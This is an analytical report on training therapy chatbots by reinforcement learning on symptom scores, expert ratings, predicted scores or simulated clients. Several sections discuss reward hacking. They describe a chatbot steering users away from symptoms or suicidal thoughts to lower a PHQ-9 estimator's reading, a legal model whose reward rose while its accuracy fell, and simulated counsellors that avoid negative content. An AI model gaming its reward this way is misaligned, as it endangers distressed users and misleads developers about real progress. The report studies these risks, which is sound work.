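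The benchmark uses 118 CBT cases of six sessions each, taken from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a synthetic collection. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, the reward model receives a summary of the treatment so far and the latest exchange, and must pick the counsellor's reply over alternatives that language models wrote to be subtly harmful. The harms come from a review of 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

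| Test | Lowest of the 16 models | Highest of the 16 models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's reply against one flawed reply | 65% | 86% | 50% |
| Counsellor's reply against four flawed replies | 40% | 73% | 20% |

Three licensed practitioners judged a sample of 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time. The best reward model was about as accurate on pairs as the least accurate practitioner.

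Zhou and colleagues examined six of the better models in detail. In pairwise comparisons, these models were right 86% of the time when the flaw was misbehaviour by the therapist, such as not listening, but 79% when it was a harmful effect of the treatment, such as loss of motivation or problems that increase after therapy. These effects build up gradually, and a far-sighted overseer most needs to notice them. Later questionnaires might detect some of them.

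Newer models may do better, since the benchmark included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Giving that model relevant CBT material raised its accuracy on pairs from 84% to 86%, while asking it to reason step by step slightly lowered its accuracy. But even a perfect score would only mean that a reward model agrees with counsellors, who could be wrong about what helps.

### Approved technique and recovery

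Research on human therapists gives some reason to worry that experts' ratings of a conversation won't predict whether the patient improves. In *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (2010), Webb, DeRubeis and Barber combined 36 studies to find out whether patients did better when their therapists followed the prescribed treatment more closely (adherence) or delivered it more skilfully (competence). The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. The correlation for competence was stronger in studies of major depression. A later review of therapy for children and adolescents, by Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2020), found a small association between adherence and outcome and none for competence.

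A correlation of 0.07 means that differences in competence account for about half of one percent of the variation in outcomes. Disagreement between raters explains little of why the correlation is so low. Even if the ratings had a reliability of only 0.59, the figure *TherapyGym* cites for the CTRS, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.07 to 0.09.

A better reply from supporters of expert judgement is that the therapists in these studies were too similar. Researchers select, train and supervise the therapists in a trial, so few are bad at their job. Height would predict success poorly among professional basketball players for the same reason, since nearly all of them are tall. Chatbots vary much more, as the rise from 0.9 to 3.4 in TherapyGym illustrates.

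For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose patients' symptom change on the PHQ-9 has a standard deviation of 5 points, and competence among trial therapists has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the CTRS scale. Both figures are guesses. With a correlation of 0.07, patients whose therapist is one standard deviation more competent than average would improve by an extra 0.35 points (0.07 × 5). TherapyGym's gain of 2.5 points on the CTRS is about four standard deviations, which would mean roughly 1.5 points of extra improvement on the PHQ-9. The estimate also assumes that competence causes the improvement, and that the relationship holds for therapists much worse than those in the studies.

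That assumption about causes could be wrong in either direction. Patients who are already improving may make their therapists look skilful, which would inflate the correlation. A good therapist may also depart from the manual when a patient isn't improving, which would make adherence look less useful than it is.

The reply is convincing for a chatbot that begins as a bad therapist, but much less so for one that experts already consider competent, because researchers found almost no relationship between ratings and recovery in that range of competence. Raising such a chatbot from 4 to 5 on the CTRS might not help its users at all, and only a trial that measured their symptoms would show whether it did.

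### Trial and error on people in distress

Reinforcement learning finds better behaviour by trying alternatives, some of which will be worse. A developer who rewards expert approval can try them on simulated patients, or in draft replies that nobody sends. To reward symptom change, the developer has to send the replies to real people. TherapyGym's model ignored a crisis in half of its sessions before training, and no one was harmed because the patients weren't real.

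A developer who favoured later scores could start with a better model by first training it on expert approval, then use symptom change to choose among replies that clinicians consider safe. This would remove much of the danger. It would also give the scores a smaller role, since experts would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

The developers of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, followed something close to the cautious policy. Nicholas Jacobson described their work to outside advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so the team trained the model on conversations written by experts. In a randomised trial, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety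 and eating disorders improved. Staff monitored all messages in near real time, stepped in when necessary, and never used the conversations for training. Although Therabot learned from examples rather than rewards, the trial suggests that a chatbot can reduce symptoms without training on symptom scores.

### What US regulators have asked for

The advisers at that meeting considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. They wanted trials to judge it by outcomes that "extend past PHQ-9". FDA minutes list daily functioning, other patient-reported outcomes, and how often the device misses safety events. The advisers also wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that developers should choose outcomes that suit the condition and the intended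 patients.

This advice supports using the PHQ-9 in trials, but not as the only test. The minutes record no discussion of whether developers should use it as a reward.

Models that change after authorisation are a harder problem for regulators. The FDA allows a company to submit a "predetermined change control plan" and later make the planned changes without a new application. In *FDA Perspective* (2025), Guerrieri, a psychiatrist at the agency, explained that a plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Guerrieri also asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI, and what limits it should place on automatic updates.

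Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the answer. Jacobson thought developers should keep testing their own models while the FDA audits the process. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, said any new therapeutic strategy that emerges in a chatbot should have its own trial.

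Areán's condition would be a serious obstacle to continuous training on symptom change, because such training is attractive precisely because it may lead to strategies nobody planned. A developer who trains on expert approval and freezes each version could meet the condition more easily, though updating the reward model might also produce a new strategy.

These questions are still open. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before authorisation and monitoring afterwards, as FDA (2026) announced. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that treats depression without a clinician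 would probably rank high on both. The FDA received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

A discussion paper imposes no requirements, and there is no authorised product to serve as a precedent. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations in September 2026, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Most mental health apps, including Ash, are on the market as wellness products that the FDA doesn't review, so for now the companies behind them decide what to reward.

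## The view that a prediction of the later score should be the reward

A developer who has followed enough users for six weeks can reward the model without waiting six weeks for each new user's score. Users who improved may have shown certain signs more often in their first week, such as sleeping better or seeing friends again. The developer can train a reward model to predict symptom change from those signs, apply it to Ruth after her first week, and use the prediction as the reward. Anderson and colleagues' value model, which predicts how a conversation will turn out, works on the same principle.

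This approach would also provide far more training data, because the reward model can score everyone who talks to the chatbot, including people who never fill in a second form. But training would then reward the chatbot for predicted improvement, whether or not users got better.

### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that arrives late. Cancer researchers, for instance, often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

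Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which some people received a treatment and others didn't, but researchers have recorded only the early signs. The other covers people whose early signs and final outcome are both known. From this second group, the researchers estimate the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average outcome Y among people with early signs s and starting characteristics x. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the average for treated people with the average for untreated people. In the simplest case, with two signs and linear relationships, the estimated effect is

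γ₁ × (effect on sign 1) + γ₂ × (effect on sign 2),

where each γ is the difference in outcome that goes with one more unit of that sign.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one. Among past users, each extra outing in the first week was associated with a further 0.8-point drop in PHQ-9 score, and each extra good night's sleep with a further 0.5-point drop. In a one-week experiment, users of the new version average 1 more outing and 0.4 more good nights' sleep than users of the old one. The new version is therefore predicted to lower scores by an extra 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 point.

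That prediction assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. That is, once we know a user's early signs and starting characteristics, knowing which version she used doesn't improve the prediction of her later score. Suppose the new version also encourages users to bring every worry to the chatbot, so that by week six they confide less in their friends. This worsens their scores by 1.5 points, but the harm doesn't show in the first week. The true effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the new version makes users slightly worse off while the index shows an improvement. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

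The assumption can also fail because of a hidden common cause, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Users with a supportive partner may go out more and also recover faster. If an outing itself contributes only 0.3 of the 0.8 points, the prediction overstates the benefit by 0.5 points, even before subtracting the harm from lost friendships.

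The developer can't detect either problem from the two sets of data alone, because neither includes both the version people used and their later scores. Athey and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate index on completed long-term experiments, and they tested one this way on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters, with data from three other Californian sites, predicted 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters would have been too high an estimate, at 11.7 points, because the early benefit faded.

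*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to what a chatbot developer would need, because it used a surrogate index to choose actions, not just to evaluate a programme. It aimed to decide which customers a company should target to increase its revenue over 18 months. Choosing by predicted 18-month revenue worked better than the company's existing practice, while choosing by revenue from the first one to six months brought no detectable gain. The index can also reduce noise, because it leaves out later events unrelated to the treatment. For example, an illness in Ruth's fifth week couldn't affect a reward calculated after her first week.

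*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from online platforms and universities on such methods. They thought that effects seldom change direction over time, and that published examples such as those from YouTube and Facebook make reversals look more common than they are. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For a therapy chatbot, that would be the PHQ-9 after two weeks, which Slingshot collected in its study with New York University.

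But the experts warned that a surrogate can stop predicting the outcome once a company tries to raise it. For example, a company might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification on day 7. That would raise activity that day without making anyone more likely to stay. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks on an advertisement predict purchases if the advertisement is informative but not if it is clickbait. The danger is moderate when a company tests a few versions designed for other reasons, but much greater in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever behaviour raises the prediction.

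### Spreading the reward over time

A developer could guard against this by keeping the real symptom change as the final reward and using predictions only to provide smaller rewards along the way. Potential-based reward shaping does this in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. It uses a "potential", Φ(s), which here could be the symptom change predicted from the conversation so far. Whenever the conversation moves from one state, s, to the next, s′, the model receives an extra reward of

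F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. (It has no connection with the γ's in the surrogate index.) The arithmetic is easiest with γ = 1. In the table below, Ruth's real symptom change is 6 in both cases, but in the second the chatbot gets her to sound more cheerful than she is.

| Time | Prediction, honest case | Extra reward | Prediction, inflated case | Extra reward |
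|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | | 3 | |
| After week 1 | 4 | +1 | 7 | +4 |
| After week 3 | 2 | −2 | 8 | +1 |
| After week 5 | 5 | +3 | 9 | +1 |
| Second form | 0 by rule | −5 | 0 by rule | −9 |
| Total extra reward | | −3 | | −3 |

Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards always sum to minus the starting prediction. Adding the real symptom change of 6 gives a total of 3 in both cases. The inflated predictions led to higher rewards in the early weeks, but the last step subtracted the excess. Since the starting prediction is fixed before the chatbot sends a message, the extra rewards can't make one policy better than another overall.

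Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that no other kind of extra reward for moving between states can be added to every task without risk of changing which policy is best. The predictor doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that a wrong potential still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, provided it is zero at the end.

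For a chatbot, the most important condition is that the real score arrives. If Ruth never fills in her second form and the developer stops counting after week five, the inflated case keeps its advantage. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer who drops the real score and rewards the prediction alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classes this as reward replacement. Myopic training would cause the same problem, because it credits each message only with its own extra reward, so the later loss doesn't count against the message that raised the prediction.

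Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only identifies which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it in the time available. Bahrpeyma describes experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

Shaping therefore speeds up training on later scores but still requires collecting them. A developer who doesn't want to collect them has to rely on the predictor alone.

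### Slingshot's PHQ-9 estimator

Slingshot has already built a model that estimates PHQ-9 scores from conversations with Ash. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) describes the work. The researchers studied 3,953 users who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and then exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in their first week. They set aside 422 of them for the final test.

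The team started with an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and replaced the part that generates words with one that outputs a single number. This model estimated a user's questionnaire total from their first week of conversation, including Ash's messages. Few users had low scores, so the team added 2,413 people who had not completed the form and used language models to estimate their scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 521 of these estimates, all below 10, and an earlier version of the team's model produced the rest.

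On the 422 test users, the estimates were off by an average of 3.98 points and had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores. Giving everyone the average score would have produced a typical error of about 5 points. The model was better at separating users who scored 10 or more from those who scored less. Given one user from each group, it would rank them correctly 88% of the time.

It also pulled its estimates towards the middle:

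| Severity band by questionnaire | Test users | Estimates in the correct band | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 29 | 3% | 6.43 |
| Mild | 54 | 57% | 3.13 |
| Moderate | 92 | 50% | 3.37 |
| Moderately severe | 120 | 45% | 3.12 |
| Severe | 127 | 40% | 5.04 |

Only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms received an estimate in that band. If the estimates are right on average, then with a correlation of 0.67, two users whose real scores differ by 6 points would receive estimates only about 2.7 points apart (0.67² × 6). The chatbot might therefore receive much less reward for a user's full recovery than her real improvement warrants.

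Some of the error comes from the questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare 750 users' transcripts with their answers. It found evidence against the overall score in 10.1% of transcripts, and in 33.3% of those from users with minimal scores. Also, 7.1% of the users gave the same answer to all nine questions, which may mean they were rushing. This evidence isn't conclusive, since someone with severe depression could honestly answer "nearly every day" nine times, and Claude Opus 4.8 could be wrong.

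Still, a quarter of the audited users in the minimal band had answered "not at all" to everything. If Ruth did that on her second form just to get it over with, her symptom change would be 16, the largest reward she could generate. Such answers would also put errors in a predictor's training data. But noise can't explain all of the estimator's error. Because the questionnaire's reliability is 0.84, a perfect measure of each user's condition would still correlate with its scores at about 0.92 (√0.84).

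A more basic problem with using the estimator as a reward is that it estimates the first score, not symptom change. It learned how people with severe depression talk differently from people with mild depression, and those differences may not be the ones that appear when a single person recovers. Ruth, for example, might always write gloomily, even when she is well.

Tieleman and colleagues propose the estimator for monitoring users, screening groups and adapting support to people who aren't improving. They don't suggest using it as a reward. They want to validate it on changes within individual users before using it even to warn that a user is getting worse, because its average error is close to the 5-point change that researchers usually consider meaningful.

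### What training on the estimator might do

Suppose a developer nevertheless defined the reward as Ruth's first score of 16 minus the latest estimate. When Ruth mentions the cancelled dinner, the chatbot could ask how she has been sleeping. She might reply that she wakes at four every morning and feels worthless, and the estimate would be 17. If the chatbot instead asked about a film she likes, they might have a pleasant chat, and the estimate would be 12. The reward would be −1 for the first question and 4 for the second, although Ruth is equally depressed in both cases.

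Training would favour whatever led users to talk less about their symptoms. This would be especially dangerous with suicidal thoughts, which rightly raise the predicted score. In the Slingshot sample, 60.6% of users reported having thoughts of death or self-harm on at least several days. A chatbot that steered them away from the subject could earn more reward while leaving them at greater risk.

The chatbot might also change the estimate through its own messages, since the estimator reads them. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, on a widely used set of depression interviews, many models got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the patients' answers. A developer could remove the chatbot's messages from the input, but the chatbot would still influence what users talked about.

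No one has published an experiment that trains a chatbot on this estimator, so these effects are predictions. They are examples of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with three possible outputs and a reward that mixes their true quality with an irrelevant feature:

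| Output | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward (0.6 × quality + 0.4 × feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the model rarely produces C, so the reward appears to be a good guide to quality. Training then makes C more common because it has the highest reward, even though it is the worst of the three. For the Slingshot estimator, the irrelevant feature might be a lack of talk about symptoms.

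The standard way to measure over-optimisation is to train a model on one reward model and score its outputs with another that was not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how Gao and colleagues did this in 2023 and used the gap between the two scores to measure how far the trained model was exploiting quirks in its reward.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more recent and severe case in legal reasoning. Researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Slingshot reportedly uses, to train a model on an imperfect stand-in for correct answers. The reward rose during training while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Its answers became longer,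 with more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early, with accuracy on a smaller test falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

Law differs from therapy, and other rewards may fail less badly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always cause a decline. If the Slingshot estimator were 2 points too high for everyone, it would still rank replies correctly and do no harm. The harmful errors are those the chatbot can increase through its behaviour, and avoiding talk of symptoms would probably produce them.

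The estimator's average error of 3.98 points is little evidence of whether it would be a safe reward, because Tieleman and colleagues measured it on conversations with a chatbot that hadn't been trained to lower the estimate. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, cites several findings that accuracy before training is a poor guide to the result afterwards. In its own experiments, the robots succeeded at their task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. A therapy chatbot could likewise reduce average symptoms and still become worse at handling suicidal thoughts.

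Developers can try to keep the predictor accurate by retraining it on users of each new version. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Retraining a predictor of symptom change also means waiting for a new round of later scores, which loses much of the time saved by using predictions. Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. This works less well if the models all learned from the same users and make the same errors.

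### Simulated clients

A developer can get an even faster substitute for the later score by having a language model play the client. After each of the chatbot's replies, the model reports the simulated client's emotional state, and the change in that state is the reward. TherapyGym also uses simulated patients, but it rewards the chatbot's technique rather than the patient's emotions.

In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling system called STREAMS in this way. One part chooses among 15 strategies, such as reassurance, clarification or confrontation, and another part writes the reply. The reward for a strategy depends on the client's emotional improvement and on progress through the planned stages of a session. The team checked the measure of emotional improvement with a separate emotion classifier to make it harder to exploit.

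They also built a more difficult client, because existing ones tended to give up their resistance after a few turns whatever the counsellor did. The new client has beliefs about itself and other people, and resists when the counsellor's approach confirms its negative expectations. Experts in cognitive behavioural therapy agreed with its emotional changes 74% to 81% of the time, depending on the language model behind it, so a reward based on those changes would still often be wrong.

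Qin and colleagues tested 19 counselling models on resistant clients, and an AI judge gave general-purpose language models the highest scores on most measures. But these models had shifted towards explaining psychology and asking for information instead of dealing with the resistance. The clients' scores on a mood questionnaire appeared to improve, which the team attributes to the clients' reduced exposure to negative content, not to therapeutic progress. If they are right, this is the same failure that the Slingshot estimator might encourage, although it occurred in simulation and without training on that questionnaire.

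*RLVER* (2025) gives a more favourable account of training on simulated users' emotions. It reports that the method resisted reward hacking and that the model didn't raise its scores just by writing longer replies, a common shortcut. A model could still learn to please simulated users in ways that wouldn't help real ones.

How much this matters depends on how closely simulated clients resemble people. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations about depression by human and simulated patients, using seven language models and two ways of instructing them. Most of the simulated patients stopped repeating their problems by about the third turn and began to reflect or change, while more than 40% of the human patients kept describing their problems in the same "stuck" way throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients also became positive sooner and wrote far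 more, averaging between 64 and 319 words a message, compared with 18 for humans.

A chatbot trained on these patients could learn that a few sympathetic replies are enough to improve someone's mood. The same approach could help very little with Ruth, who might send three short messages and then say she is tired.

Privacy rules make real therapy transcripts hard to obtain, so the human conversations in PSI-Bench came from actors and crowd workers. This makes the exact differences uncertain, but 20 mental health professionals who compared pairs of simulated conversations largely agreed with the benchmark about which were more realistic. Larger language models weren't reliably more realistic. In one model family, the smaller model was more realistic with both sets of instructions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too coherent and self-aware to sound like patients.

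## How much a late score reveals about a single message

Ruth's second form records how a real person felt after six weeks, so it avoids the main weakness of predicted scores and simulated clients. But it gives only one number, and by then the chatbot may have sent her 500 messages.

### One reward for every message

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes Group Relative Policy Optimization, estimate how to change the parameters so that the average reward rises. When the only reward comes at the end, the estimate from one user is

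g = (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum, Σ, runs over all the chatbot's messages to that user, from t = 1 to the last.

R is Ruth's symptom change, 6. The term b is the change the developer would have predicted at the start. If her expected score was 12, then b is 16 − 12 = 4, and R − b is 2, so she ended 2 points better than expected. On the right, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave message aₜ after the conversation so far, sₜ. The gradient of this probability's logarithm, written with ∇, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that message more likely.

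On the evening when Ruth cancelled dinner, the policy gave a 60% probability to sympathy, 30% to a question about her fear and 10% to suggesting a text, and the model sent the question. For simplicity, this example assumes that the model has one parameter for each reply, and that raising it makes that reply more likely. The gradient is +0.7 for the question (1 minus its probability), −0.6 for sympathy and −0.1 for the suggestion (minus their probabilities). Multiplying by R − b = 2 and by a small step size of 0.01 changes the parameters by +0.014, −0.012 and −0.002. The next time this situation arises, the question has a probability of about 30.5% instead of 30%. If Ruth had ended 2 points worse than expected, it would be about 29.5%.

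The factor R − b stands outside the sum, so it multiplies every message's term equally. The question about dinner, a clumsy joke in week two and a "good night" in week five all get a credit of +2. Crediting each message only with the rewards that follow it wouldn't help, because the same single reward follows all 500. A discount factor would only weight messages by when they were sent. At 0.99 per message, the first message would get less than 1% of the last one's credit, although the first conversations may matter most.

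The method can still work, because errors in credit tend to cancel over many users. A clumsy joke will appear in some courses of therapy that went better than expected and some that went worse. A message that helps will appear slightly more often in the better ones, so its credits will add up to a small positive total. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but each user's contribution to it is mostly noise.

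Subtracting b removes some of that noise. Most users' scores fall, so without the subtraction, training would reinforce almost everything the chatbot wrote, especially to users who started with high scores and had the furthest to fall. Subtracting b adds no bias, because the question's gradient is +0.7 on the 30% of occasions when the model asks it and −0.3 on the other 70%, which averages to zero. The effect of subtracting any value the developer fixed before the reply therefore cancels out in the long run. More accurate predictions remove more noise, but if predicted and actual outcomes correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation falls only from 6 points to 5.2.

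Heavy users also count for more unless the developer corrects for it, because the sum has a term for every message. In the study of Ash by Hull and colleagues, the number of messages per user averaged 633, with a standard deviation of 928. A user who receives 2,000 messages adds 40 times as many terms as one who receives 50.

### How many users it takes to judge one message

A late score could reveal very little about a single message. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot sends 500 messages in six weeks, that its choices of what to say in them together explain 5% of the variation in users' outcomes, and that each choice contributes equally and independently. Then one choice explains 0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.0001 of the variation, and its correlation with the outcome is the square root of that, 0.01.

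The number of users needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ r².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. For r = 0.01, n is about 78,000. The formula agrees with Hull and colleagues' power calculation for their study, in which 300 users were enough to detect a correlation of about 0.16.

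Reinforcement learning adjusts the model after each batch of users in the direction of the estimated effect, whether or not the estimate is statistically significant. How often that direction is wrong depends on the same noise. With 1,000 users, the estimated effect of one such choice would have the right sign about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every message is unique. Training that makes a model more likely to ask Ruth about her fear also makes it more likely to ask other people similar questions. Suppose 50 of the 500 messages involve the same choice between asking and sympathising, and that asking helps equally each time. The number of times the chatbot asks then explains 50 times as much variation as any single choice, and about 1,600 users are enough.

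But a question that helps Ruth on a calm evening may be the wrong one when she has just been crying. If a developer wants the model to distinguish such moments more finely, there are fewer examples of each, and the requirement moves back toward 78,000.

Some messages may also matter much more than others. If one reply explained 1% of the variation in later scores, detecting its effect would take only about 780 users. Replies in a crisis might have effects this large, but few users will have a crisis at the same point in the same kind of conversation.

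### Comparing whole versions

It is much easier to find out in a randomised trial whether one version of a chatbot is better than another, because the effects of all 500 messages add up. The number of users needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the true difference between the versions. An illustrative σ of 6 points is close to the 5.99 that Hull and colleagues found for PHQ-9 scores at week six.

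| True difference on the PHQ-9 | Users needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 140 |
| 1 point | 560 |
| 0.5 points | 2,260 |
| 0.25 points | 9,030 |

All of these users have to return the second form. A company with many thousands of users could reach the numbers in the first three rows, but the last row is for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which recommender platforms found hard to exceed even with large changes to their ranking.

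Comparing versions gives a developer much less guidance than a gradient would. The developer learns that version B is better, but not which of its messages made the difference, so someone has to work out what to change in version C. In practice this makes the direct view similar to the cautious one, because a developer who can only choose between whole versions runs the trials that supporters of expert judgement already want, then keeps the better version.

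### No reruns and long waits

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares several replies to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the prompt can't explain why some did better. To do this with later scores, the developer would need several copies of Ruth, each starting at 16 on the same day and living through the same six weeks. Other users with a first score of 16 are a poor substitute, because they have different jobs, families and illnesses. The expected score replaces the group average in the formula, but it can only account for what the developer knew at the start.

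*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a paper on training Ash, describes experiments that replay the openings of the same 1,500 real conversations with a fixed simulated user, which can be reset so that only the chatbot's policy varies. The paper explains that it did not use the PHQ-9 because symptom change is "not measurable at this scale", since questionnaires are a burden and many users drop out.

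The outcome in these experiments is instead the probability that the user will return, as estimated by a model from a finished conversation. A classifier also labels each chatbot message, together with the user's next reply, for particular behaviours. The paper's reasons for this choice of outcome are that people have to return to benefit, and that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9. That association is weak support, because people who are recovering may have more energy to use the app.

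Waiting for real scores also limits how often the model can learn. If users talk to the chatbot for six weeks and the developer needs two more to collect forms and retrain, each round takes eight weeks, so the developer can complete about six a year. The legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* had 476 steps, which would take almost 80 years at six steps a year. A developer could get more from each round by recruiting more users or making several updates from the same data, but only up to a point.

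Enrolling new users every day doesn't solve this. Scores would arrive daily, but each would reflect messages from a policy up to eight weeks old, and the formula is only valid if the current policy wrote them. For each message, the standard correction multiplies the user's result by the message's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If an update made each of Ruth's 500 messages 1% more likely in relative terms, such as 30.3% instead of 30%, her result would be multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it made each one 1% less likely, her result would be multiplied by about 0.007. A few users would soon dominate the estimate. Developers can cap the ratios, which makes training more stable but no longer fully corrects for the age of the data.

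More frequent questionnaires would help a little. With a weekly PHQ-9, each change in score would cover about 80 messages instead of 500. But the form asks about the past two weeks, so consecutive forms would cover some of the same days. The average Ash user's score also fell by less than a point a week, which is smaller than the measurement error of about 2.8 points in the difference between two forms, estimated earlier from test-retest reliability. A predictor of the later score could also supply earlier rewards, but training on a prediction carries risks.

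### How much therapists' choices matter

The 5% in the worked example is a guess, but research on human therapists gives some idea of whether it is reasonable. Some studies measure how much patients' outcomes vary from therapist to therapist. If some therapists' patients consistently improve more than others', something about those therapists probably affects the outcome.

Most estimates of how much outcomes vary between therapists are small. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, cites Baldwin and Imel's meta-analysis of 45 studies, which attributed 5% of the variation in outcomes to therapists, as well as individual estimates of 8% and 17%. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) reports that most studies found between 5% and 10%, and some found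 almost no difference between therapists. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, therapists accounted for 17% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores and 8% in GAD-7 scores, but the margins of error were wide (7% to 36% for the PHQ-9). Ratings of the therapists' competence didn't predict which patients improved.

Even if therapists account for only 5% of the variance in scores, the differences between them matter to patients. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, therapists' averages have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and two therapists picked at random would typically differ by about 1.5 points. A developer could detect a difference of that size between two chatbots with about 250 users each.

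Good therapists are harder to identify individually. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* ranked 61 therapists by their patients' average improvement and found that therapists accounted for 5.8% of the variation. Eight were significantly better than average and ten were significantly worse. The other 43 were statistically indistinguishable from average, even though each therapist's result reflected all their work with every patient they had in the study.

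How much outcomes depend on the therapist seems to vary with the type of therapy. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* compared CBT, the more standardised treatment, with psychodynamic therapy. Differences between therapists accounted for 2% of the variation in clinicians' ratings of depression in CBT and 16% in psychodynamic therapy. If this holds for chatbots, rewarding later scores has less room to improve a model that its developer keeps close to a CBT manual.

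A chatbot's choices could explain more than any of these figures. A therapist's good and bad choices may average out across patients, and a mistake that all therapists make won't show up as a difference between them. The choices could also explain less, because the figures include the effects of personal qualities that no choice of message could reproduce. The figures make 5% a plausible guess for all the choices together, but they don't show that it is right.

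### What transcripts reveal about outcomes

A more direct approach is to compare what therapists wrote with how their patients fared. *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) did this for CBT delivered by instant messaging in England. The study started with 90,934 session transcripts from 17,572 patients, and the final analysis included 14,899 patients. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at their first assessment and before every session.

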